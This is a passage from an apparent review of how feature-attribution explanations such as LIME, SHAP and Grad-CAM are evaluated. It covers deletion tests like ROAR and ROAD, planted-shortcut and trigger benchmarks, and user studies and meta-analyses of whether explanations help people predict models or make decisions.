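Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM, but others have used ROAR to test Grad-CAM and SHAP on small photographs. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports a good result for Grad-CAM, but a bad one for DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. When DeepSHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% were gone. ROAR has faults that make it unsafe to conclude from these results that Grad-CAM finds what matters and SHAP does not.

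One problem with ROAR is that it scores a new network instead of the one being explained. Suppose two parts of an image carry the same information and the original network uses only one. Removing that part doesn't reduce the new network's accuracy, because the new network learns to use the other part. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both the change of network and the duplicate information. They recommended removing pixels in several stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy would show when the last copy had been removed.

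Another fault of ROAR is that the holes it leaves can reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that says whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a hole in the same place. The new network can then infer the answer from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score. They tested for this by training a network on only the outlines of the removed areas. It identified the object in almost 80% of cases, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

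Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, fills each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the removed areas hard to recognize. They ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The two rankings agreed more with the new filling, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with −0.01 for the usual filling. Rankings with and without retraining also became very similar, so ROAD omits retraining and takes under 1% of the computing time of a test that includes it.

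But neither test can distinguish a faithful heatmap from one that scores well because of its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph without using a model. A retrained network was right 71% of the time when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle of the same total area. Removing a solid block destroys more information because neighbouring pixels, which could have filled in for one another, are removed together.

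Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of several methods before running the tests. They prove that blurring a heatmap without using the model cannot add information about the model, so blurring should not consistently improve scores if the tests measure faithfulness. But two kinds of blurring improved the average ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 154 of 162. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) nevertheless relies on ROAD to guard against leakage when it argues that its method is more faithful.

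Grad-CAM was the exception in Song and colleagues' experiments, because blurring had no clear effect on its scores. Its heatmaps are already coarse, and coarse heatmaps score well in these tests. The 2021 paper in which Grad-CAM did well raises a similar suspicion. Smoothing the heatmaps of the paper's own method raised that method's score to about Grad-CAM's level. Grad-CAM's success in ROAR is therefore poor evidence that it is more faithful than methods with sharper heatmaps.

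### Training an explainer to pass the test

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, argue that if good deletion and insertion curves make a heatmap faithful, then software should optimize the curves directly. They train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce heatmaps that do so. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, averaged over four image classifiers.

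| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE, which covers random parts of the image | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 |
| Grad-SHAP, a gradient-based relative of SHAP | 0.343 |

Møller and colleagues did not test LIME or the original Grad-CAM. Their own method came fifth on one of the four classifiers.

The result shows that the curves can be optimized, which weakens them as evidence. Ra-NEM was trained on images with pixels blacked out or blurred, and the test removed pixels in the same two ways, so a high score means that the network learned its task. The heatmaps do correctly show which pixels change the output most when blacked out or blurred. But an optimizer could also find patterns of black pixels that change the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to its original prediction.

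The low score for Grad-SHAP is weak evidence against SHAP for a different reason. Even exact SHAP scores do not always produce the best deletion curve. For $3x_1 + 5x_2x_3$ at (1,1,1), SHAP ranks $x_1$ first, and deleting the features in SHAP's order gives outputs of 5, 0 and 0, with an average of 1.67. Deleting $x_2$ first and then $x_1$ gives 3, 0 and 0, with an average of 1. A lower average is better, so the second order does better on the deletion test even though the SHAP scores are exact.

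### Planting a shortcut

In a ground-truth test, the experimenter decides in advance what the model should learn. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in their training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo forest 97% of the time with no animal in the image, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

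They compared the heatmaps for 190 images with two reference answers. The strict reference gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The relaxed reference weights the background by its attribution in an image of the same background without an animal. The table shows the structural similarity (SSIM) between heatmap and reference for five of the 15 methods, where 1 means identical.

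| Method | Strict reference | Relaxed reference |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could identify the background shortcut. LIME and Kernel SHAP did about as well as most of the gradient methods, although Kernel SHAP scored lowest of the 15 methods on the relaxed reference. Grad-CAM was not one of the 15.

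The scores are only a rough guide to faithfulness, though. The strict reference gives the animals no credit, which is wrong if the network also used them along with the backgrounds. The relaxed reference depends on an attribution, so a method can score well partly by being consistent across images. The choice of reference also matters a lot, since VarGrad ranked best on one and nearly worst on the other. Finally, the shortcut was easy to find because it filled most of the picture.

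In another experiment from the same paper, 10% of the training images were deliberately given the wrong label. For each method, the heatmaps for a mislabelled image closely resembled those from a network trained with the correct label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. This makes heatmaps a poor tool for finding wrong labels, but it doesn't prove them unfaithful, because a network may rely on the same part of a dog whichever label it has learned.

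Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw images, predictions and heatmaps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background, which some people still recommended. Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. A heatmap can therefore highlight a planted shortcut without leading its viewers to reject the model. The study didn't test heatmaps from LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM.

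### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in those experiments knew which shortcut to look for. A developer who inherits a network usually doesn't, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations for users who don't know the shortcut. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of a single class. In one case, the tag appeared on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

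They then checked whether each network used its signal. They took images that the network had not assigned to the planted class, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal. This check is stronger than the one on empty backgrounds because it measures the signal's effect on ordinary images.

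With both kinds of network available, they could ask three separate questions about each method:

- If the image contains the signal, does the heatmap for the spurious network highlight it? For the tag and the stripes the attribution methods generally did, but they were less effective for the blur.
- If the image does not contain the signal, does the heatmap look different from a normal network's? The methods could not conclusively reveal the shortcut this way.
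- If the image contains the signal but the network ignores it, does the heatmap leave it alone? Often it did not, so a user could accuse a sound network of relying on the tag.

The false alarms are evidence of unfaithfulness. The failure on images without the signal is a limit of explaining single predictions, because a faithful explanation of one prediction need not mention a tag that isn't in the picture. The practical remedy is to look at images that contain the suspected signal. LIME succeeded with the huskies and wolves this way, since the snow was plainly visible in the pictures the students saw.

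The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, while others saw influential training images or scores for named concepts such as "stripes". A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts. None of the three kinds of explanation was effective in helping uninformed participants detect the shortcut. Among participants who had been told, only the concept scores were effective, and only for visible signals. Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based attribution methods in the 2022 paper, but not LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM, so the results only suggest that those three may fail in the same way.

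Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the heatmaps contained more information than this suggests. They first showed that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. On simple drawings of shapes, an ideal heatmap scored 1.00 for finding a known shortcut, but a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.97. They proposed training a classifier to guess whether a heatmap came from a spurious or a normal network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks of each kind and set aside 30 of each to test the classifier.

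Given heatmaps, the classifier told the networks apart correctly 80% of the time when the signal was a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the image, compared with 50% for guessing. It could often do so even with heatmaps of images without the signal, if the images belonged to the class in which the signal had been planted. Much of this information was in patterns that people could not see. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of networks with the same shortcut, which a developer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have. The experiment shows that the heatmaps differ, but not how anyone could use the difference to find a new fault.

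In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou and colleagues designed a stricter way to force a model to use a known feature. They changed the dataset so that little else predicts the label. For example, if an experimenter assigns labels by coin toss and then adds a watermark to every image with one of the labels, a network that beats chance on new images must be using the watermark. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, the attribution methods tested in this study were not effective when the planted feature was invisible to the eye, which agrees with the result for the blurred background.

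In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues sabotaged an image classifier by planting 12 triggers, each of which made it give a wrong answer chosen in advance. They then tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, and the methods often failed to pick it out. A real investigator would have a harder task, because she would first need to find an image containing a trigger, and a saboteur would choose a trigger that doesn't occur by accident.

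Planted triggers can also fix problems with the deletion test. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) starts with an image that contains a trigger and an otherwise identical clean copy. It replaces the pixels that the explanation scores highest with those at the same positions in the clean copy, instead of blacking them out. If those pixels cover the trigger, the replacement removes it and the network should return to its normal prediction. This leaves no strange holes in the image, and the shape of the replaced area reveals little or nothing about the class.

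### When a useless-looking feature deserves credit

Ground-truth tests assume that the experimenter knows which features a model should use. This can go wrong even for a model with two inputs, as Haufe and colleagues showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Let $s$ be the signal we want to predict and $n$ be noise unrelated to it, and suppose the model receives

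$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best possible model is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. It must include $x_2$, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about $s$. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable.

Weighing a patient in a wheelchair works the same way. The scale shows the combined weight of the patient and chair, and the model subtracts the weight of the chair. Suppose the total is 3 kg above average and the chair is 2 kg above average, so the patient is 1 kg above average. Interventional SHAP gives the total a score of 3 and the chair a score of −2. Conditional SHAP also gives the chair a negative score. If the weights of patients and chairs are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, it gives the total 1.25 and the chair −0.25.

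These scores are faithful because the model does subtract the chair's weight. But someone who takes them as facts about patients might wrongly conclude that people in heavy chairs tend to be lighter. Whether the −2 is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer checking the model needs to see it, but it would mislead a medical researcher looking for signs of disease. Similarly, a network might compare a patch of lung with the surrounding area to correct for the X-ray's exposure, and a heatmap that highlights the surrounding area would then be right.

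Suppressor variables can also mislead the people who design tests. To show that deletion without retraining is unreliable, Hooker and colleagues created a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. All 16 also contained a shared disturbance. They deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features highest and removed features in that order. The accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, which made this bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features, and they counted this as a success for ROAR.

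But the original model did use the other 12 features. If feature $i$ contains the label's signal with strength $a_i$ and the disturbance with strength $d_i$, its weight in the best linear model is proportional to

$$a_i - c\,d_i$$

where $c$ is the same for all the features and is zero only by coincidence. For the 12 uninformative features $a_i$ is 0, but the weight generally isn't, because the model uses them to subtract the disturbance. Removing them really does damage its predictions. ROAR showed which features a new model would need, while the simple deletion test came closer to showing what the old one was doing.

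### Measurements from 2026

Some recent results are more favourable to LIME and SHAP. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, checked the scores against the models' behaviour on two tables of data, on Californian house prices and wine quality. They trained 85 models on each table and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's. For each prediction, they shifted each feature by the same standardized amount and recorded how far the output moved. If the scores are faithful in this sense, shifting features with larger scores should move the output more.

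| | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and effects | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Top feature moved the output no more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Ratio of the top two scores did not match their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random scores would have a correlation of about zero, so both methods carry information about these models. The order of the features is much more trustworthy than the size of the scores. A low score also doesn't reliably mean that a feature can be ignored. On average, 26% to 33% of the features with scores near zero still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation when Spieker and colleagues shifted them.

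The test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, which measures distance from the average rather than sensitivity to a shift. For the model $10x_1 + x_2$, with both features averaging 0 in the background data, the SHAP scores at (0,2) are 0 and 2. But shifting $x_1$ by 1 moves the output by 10, while shifting $x_2$ by 1 moves it by only 1. The scores are exactly right, yet they rank the features in the wrong order for this test. The correlation of 0.63 is therefore a fair estimate of how well SHAP scores on that table predict the effect of changing a feature, but it doesn't mean that they were computed badly.

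Spieker and colleagues also compared explanations across equally good models. LIME almost always ranked the same feature first for all of them, while SHAP ranked different features first for 10–12% of the pairs. When SHAP gave two models different top features, each model was usually no more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. Many of the differences between SHAP explanations therefore did not match differences in how the models responded to shifts.

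In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognizable, such as praise. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score the features. They then increased the activity of 116 of the features in GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how its tendency to predict "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

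Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the correlations were only 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. The sign of the average SHAP score did not predict whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". SHAP agreed more closely with Integrated Gradients and a related gradient method than with the measured effects.

The failure on direction comes partly from how the study used SHAP. For a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its mean in the test reviews and its mean in the background reviews. Both sets of reviews came from the same collection, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly chance. The classifier's plain weights did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41. The study also applied SHAP to the small classifiers but measured effects on GPT-2,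 so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a classifier could have scored badly.

The same study included a ground-truth test with 100 pairs of sentences for each of two kinds of edit. Xie and Al-Moubayed either added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only emotional word. They then measured how often SHAP gave a feature that the edit had changed a higher score than one that it had not. SHAP did so 79% of the time for added clauses but only 52% of the time for deleted words, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

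Language models can also explain their own decisions in words, with almost no extra computation. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared these self-explanations with post-hoc methods in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* The task was deciding whether two records, such as two listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Across three language models and ten datasets, the models' explanations of which details mattered were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Post-hoc explanations were significantly more trustworthy, but they required so many runs of the language model that Teofili and colleagues called the computation prohibitive. Their compromise starts a post-hoc search from the model's own explanation, which gives explanations of similar quality to the post-hoc ones with as little as a tenth of the computation. The post-hoc methods were CERTA, LEMON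 and Minun, which are designed for matching records, so the result supports testing a model from outside in general more than it supports LIME or SHAP in particular.

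## Whether explanations help people predict a model and find its errors

A faithful explanation can still fail if people misread it. Researchers therefore also test what people learn about a model from explanations, often through forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input. Suppose a loan model rejects everyone with high debt. Someone who has learned this from explained examples should be able to predict that the model will reject a new applicant with high debt. Ratings of trust or satisfaction can't test this, because people may feel they understand a model and still predict it badly.

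Forward simulation tests are easy to design badly. A LIME explanation usually includes an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees one for a test case can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. They also noticed that anyone who knows the right answers can easily predict a model that is 90% accurate without knowing how it works, so they chose test cases on which the model was wrong half the time.

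Hase and Bansal added a second test, called counterfactual simulation. The person sees an input, the model's prediction and an explanation of that prediction, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of the input. This is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know, which is whether changing the application would change the decision.

### LIME on tables and text

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether an excerpt from a film review was positive. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's outputs for the same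 new cases again. The table combines the results of the forward and counterfactual tests.

| | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data | 70.7% | +11.3 points | 2.4 to 20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 point | −8.6 to 10.6 |

LIME's gain on census data was the only clear one among ten combinations of explanation method and data. If none of the methods worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. No group answered twice without explanations, so some of the gain may have come from practice. But students who saw other kinds of explanation for the census data gained only 0.3 to 5.3 points, so practice probably doesn't account for all of it. The group that gained least saw LIME together with three other explanations, so either the extra explanations made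 LIME less helpful or LIME's success was partly luck.

One of the film reviews shows how LIME can fail. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the students had to predict the rating after three of its words changed. LIME had assigned all three words weights below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so the students had no reason from the explanation to expect the rating to become negative, as it did. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

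The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for both kinds of data, even though it hardly helped with the film reviews. The ratings also didn't predict whether a student would answer correctly. For the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, so a weak link is still possible.

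### How people read the scores

To study how people use the scores, *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's output from tables with five features. The students saw LIME or SHAP explanations in one of two forms. Some charts showed signed scores, which counted for or against the prediction, and others showed only the sizes of the scores that supported it.

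Everyone who saw signed scores ended up adding up the bars, often counting only the longest, and choosing the class that came out ahead. With SHAP this often works, because the scores plus the base value equal the model's output. But a student can read the prediction off the chart this way without knowing anything about how the model treats each feature. She can also go wrong if she forgets the base value. If the average applicant has a 30% chance of approval, an applicant whose scores add up to +10 percentage points has a 40% chance. A lender that requires 50% will reject the applicant, although the bars point towards approval.

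Without signs, the students split into three groups. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the highest-scoring features. Others guessed the direction of each score and added up the scores. A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the feature values. One student, for example, chose the first class of wine whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher score than alcohol. This is a mistake because the importance of a feature depends on its value. Some students became confused and stopped using the explanations.

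When the scores were hidden, students tried to remember them from earlier cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of this kind of reasoning, in which a remembered case $x'$ influences the judgement of a new case $x$ with strength

$$S(x,x') = e^{-\alpha\, d(x,x')}\,(\Delta t)^{-\lambda}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two cases and $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw the old one. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ control how quickly the influence fades with distance and time. In a larger study, this model combined with the students' strategies fitted people's answers better than ordinary machine-learning models did. Memory may therefore explain part of the poor results in forward simulation. Some of Hase and Bansal's students also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples.

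Professionals can misuse these tools too. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of SHAP and of additive models, whose curves people can read directly. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, according to a university course summary by Jude (2020). Because the study covered both, the problem may not be limited to post-hoc explanations.

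In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. They found that curiosity drove novices' use of such tools, while efficiency and caution drove experts' use. Caution may protect experts from some mistakes, but they could still misread the scores.

### Predicting a network from heatmaps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran forward simulation tests on images with 1,150 online participants. People first saw images with the network's predictions, and most people also saw heatmaps. They were then shown new images without heatmaps and predicted the network's output. Each person saw only one kind of explanation or none, so practice could not favour one condition over another. One control group saw heatmaps that marked visually striking areas and were unrelated to the network.

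The experiment had three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the image background. In the second, a network distinguished two kinds of leaf that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ordinary photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table shows people's average accuracy over three rounds of each task.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Misclassified photographs |
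|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated heatmap | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Grad-CAM helped people a great deal with the huskies and somewhat with the leaves. The husky test had the comparison group that Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment lacked, though it used Grad-CAM instead of LIME. On the misclassified photographs, people did slightly worse with Grad-CAM than with no explanation, and none of the other five heatmap methods clearly helped.

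Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, gives a convincing reason for the difference, which matches Rudin's objection that heatmaps show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. A heatmap can therefore reveal that a network is relying on snow instead of the animal, but it doesn't help someone predict which of two similar fox species the network will choose.

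### Recognizing wrong predictions

Another way to test understanding is to ask people when a model is wrong. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people photographs with a network's label and confidence for each, and asked whether the label was right. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest came from photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the network. Some people also saw a heatmap, while others saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

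| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. In that estimate, heatmaps raised accuracy on the everyday images by up to 4 points compared with showing the label and confidence alone. But the heatmaps of the main object brought a similar gain, and a separate program made them without using any information about the classifier. The gain therefore doesn't show that people learned anything about the network. Nguyen and colleagues had also planned to test SHAP, but dropped it after a pilot study because its heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

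Experts seemed to do worse with Grad-CAM than with similar training images. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who used similar training images were right 77% of the time. No expert worked without an explanation, so the follow-up doesn't show whether either kind improved accuracy.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used a harder test with nearly 1,000 participants. They saw four possible predictions for an image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. The class names were hidden, so participants had to rely on the explanations. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When participants saw one prediction at a time, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

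The study tested Grad-CAM and three image networks designed to be interpretable. Two of those networks explain a prediction by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images, but people often judged differently which parts looked alike. This is a problem for the proposal to replace black boxes with interpretable models, at least for images, because an interpretable network may still not help people notice its mistakes.

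Participants still liked having explanations. They said they would give them up only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. A company that asked its customers whether they wanted explanations would therefore get a clear yes, but would learn little about whether the explanations helped anyone find errors.

### The pattern across 68 studies

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Benefits appeared in 26 of the 47, null effects in 33 and harm in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because many studies had several results, and they don't measure the size of the effects. Müller did not exclude studies with weak methods, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

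The task explains much of the variation. Heatmaps were more likely to help when people had to answer questions about the network than when they had to classify the image themselves. The most consistent evidence was that heatmaps helped people find biases, such as a network's reliance on the background, though in studies where researchers planted a shortcut, people did not always reject the faulty model. In tasks about the network, heatmaps tended to help more when its predictions were wrong.

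This supports the view of heatmaps as heuristics for developers. The evidence is mainly about Grad-CAM, which appeared in 57% of the studies, compared with 10% for LIME. The review covers only images, so it provides no evidence on whether SHAP helps people understand a credit model. In the review, other types of explanation usually did better than heatmaps alone, but many of those comparisons came from researchers presenting their own new method.

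### Asking questions about an explanation

If people misread explanations, it might help to let them ask questions. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested this with 42 people who predicted hourly demand for rental bicycles with the help of a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so that it made strange mistakes, such as predicting higher demand in strong wind. The model was additive, and everyone could see its curve for each feature. Half of them could also ask a chatbot about the model, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers.

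After a practice phase, both groups worked without this assistance. Their predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model. They also answered about 48% of questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, and identified about 33% of its weak spots, compared with 17% for guessing. The chatbot made no detectable difference.

These are preliminary results from a small group, and many participants made little use of the assistance. Nobody worked without the curves, so we can't tell how much they helped. Participants may have corrected some of the model's mistakes just by knowing that few people cycle in a gale. The experiment also did not use LIME or SHAP, whose scores are harder to interpret than an additive model's curves.

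### Do more faithful explanations help people more?

Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted when a method would be useful, though researchers often assume that methods with higher faithfulness scores help people more. Measures of how complicated the heatmaps looked, or how hard it was to see what they showed, were better predictors. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, how well a heatmap matched the object's position was at best weakly correlated with people's accuracy (correlations between −0.12 and 0.22), but this match measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

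These results don't prove that faithfulness is unimportant. The usual measures of faithfulness have serious faults, and heatmaps from different methods also differ in sharpness and complexity, which may affect people more than faithfulness does. A fair test has to vary only faithfulness.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted jagged curves into two classes. Each curve contained a short bump if it was in class A or a short dip if it was in class B, and coloured highlights marked the place. The rest of the curve had bumps and dips of similar size, so people needed the highlights to find the one that determined the class. The highlights didn't show which class it was, so people still had to look at the curve.

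The researchers made the highlights themselves to look like a feature attribution, instead of using LIME or SHAP. This let them shift the highlights sideways by an exact amount, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area fell in the right place. Each participant saw highlights at only one of these levels. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for another 20 without feedback.

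| Correct share of highlights | Average accuracy | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was clearly lower when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. At 85%, it was 6.6 percentage points lower, but this result was inconclusive because the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

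Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold between 100% and 70%, because accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%. But this is weak evidence, since people at the 70% level were already close to guessing and accuracy had little room to fall further.

Even fully correct highlights helped only some people. With them, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly, while many others did little better than chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. People can therefore predict a model well without being able to explain it. Some participants may have learned to recognize the right shape under the highlights without being able to put it into words.

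Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what they had learned. At the 70% level, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at the 100% level. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, and even then by no more than 0.43.

The experiment shows that errors in an explanation can harm understanding, but its overlap percentages, such as 85%, don't correspond to particular scores for real methods on a deletion test. LIME or SHAP may also make errors that look quite different from a sideways shift. Baer and colleagues had no group without highlights, so they can't say whether bad highlights are worse than none.

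Large errors in an explanation are thus a good reason to expect that it won't help people, but a high faithfulness score doesn't mean that it will. Small differences between two methods' scores are an even weaker basis for choosing between them. A developer can test the methods on people instead. Colin and colleagues estimate that this costs about $50 per method and task.

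## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

People usually use a model to help them make a decision, such as how to diagnose a patient or whether to block a payment, and rarely to predict the model's output. An explanation that helps them predict the output may not help with the decision. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that included both kinds of task. How well people predicted the model's output with an explanation did not indicate how much the explanation helped them with the real task.

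### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Studies of decisions also need a control condition in which people see the model's predictions without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that a study by Lundberg and colleagues lacked one. In that study, five anaesthetists judged from recordings of past operations which patients were at risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than unaided. But none of them saw the predictions without the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether SHAP helped.

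*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). All the experiments used tasks with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether a borrower would repay a loan, and gave different people different kinds of support. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary.

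| Explanations and predictions compared with | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Predictions alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Predictions alone, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Predictions alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Predictions alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is very small. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the effect is 0.9 points, or about one more right answer in 110 decisions. The average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of the people who see only predictions, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

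Even this estimate may be too high, because the studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. Haag rated each experiment's risk by checking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly and whether they had excluded many participants afterwards. In the low-risk studies, the effect was not statistically significant, although the interval includes a modest benefit.

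After Haag removed five unusual results, the average effect was still 0.10 and most of the variation between studies had disappeared. Most of these experiments are therefore compatible with a similar, small gain, rather than with large benefits in some tasks and harm in others that average out near zero.

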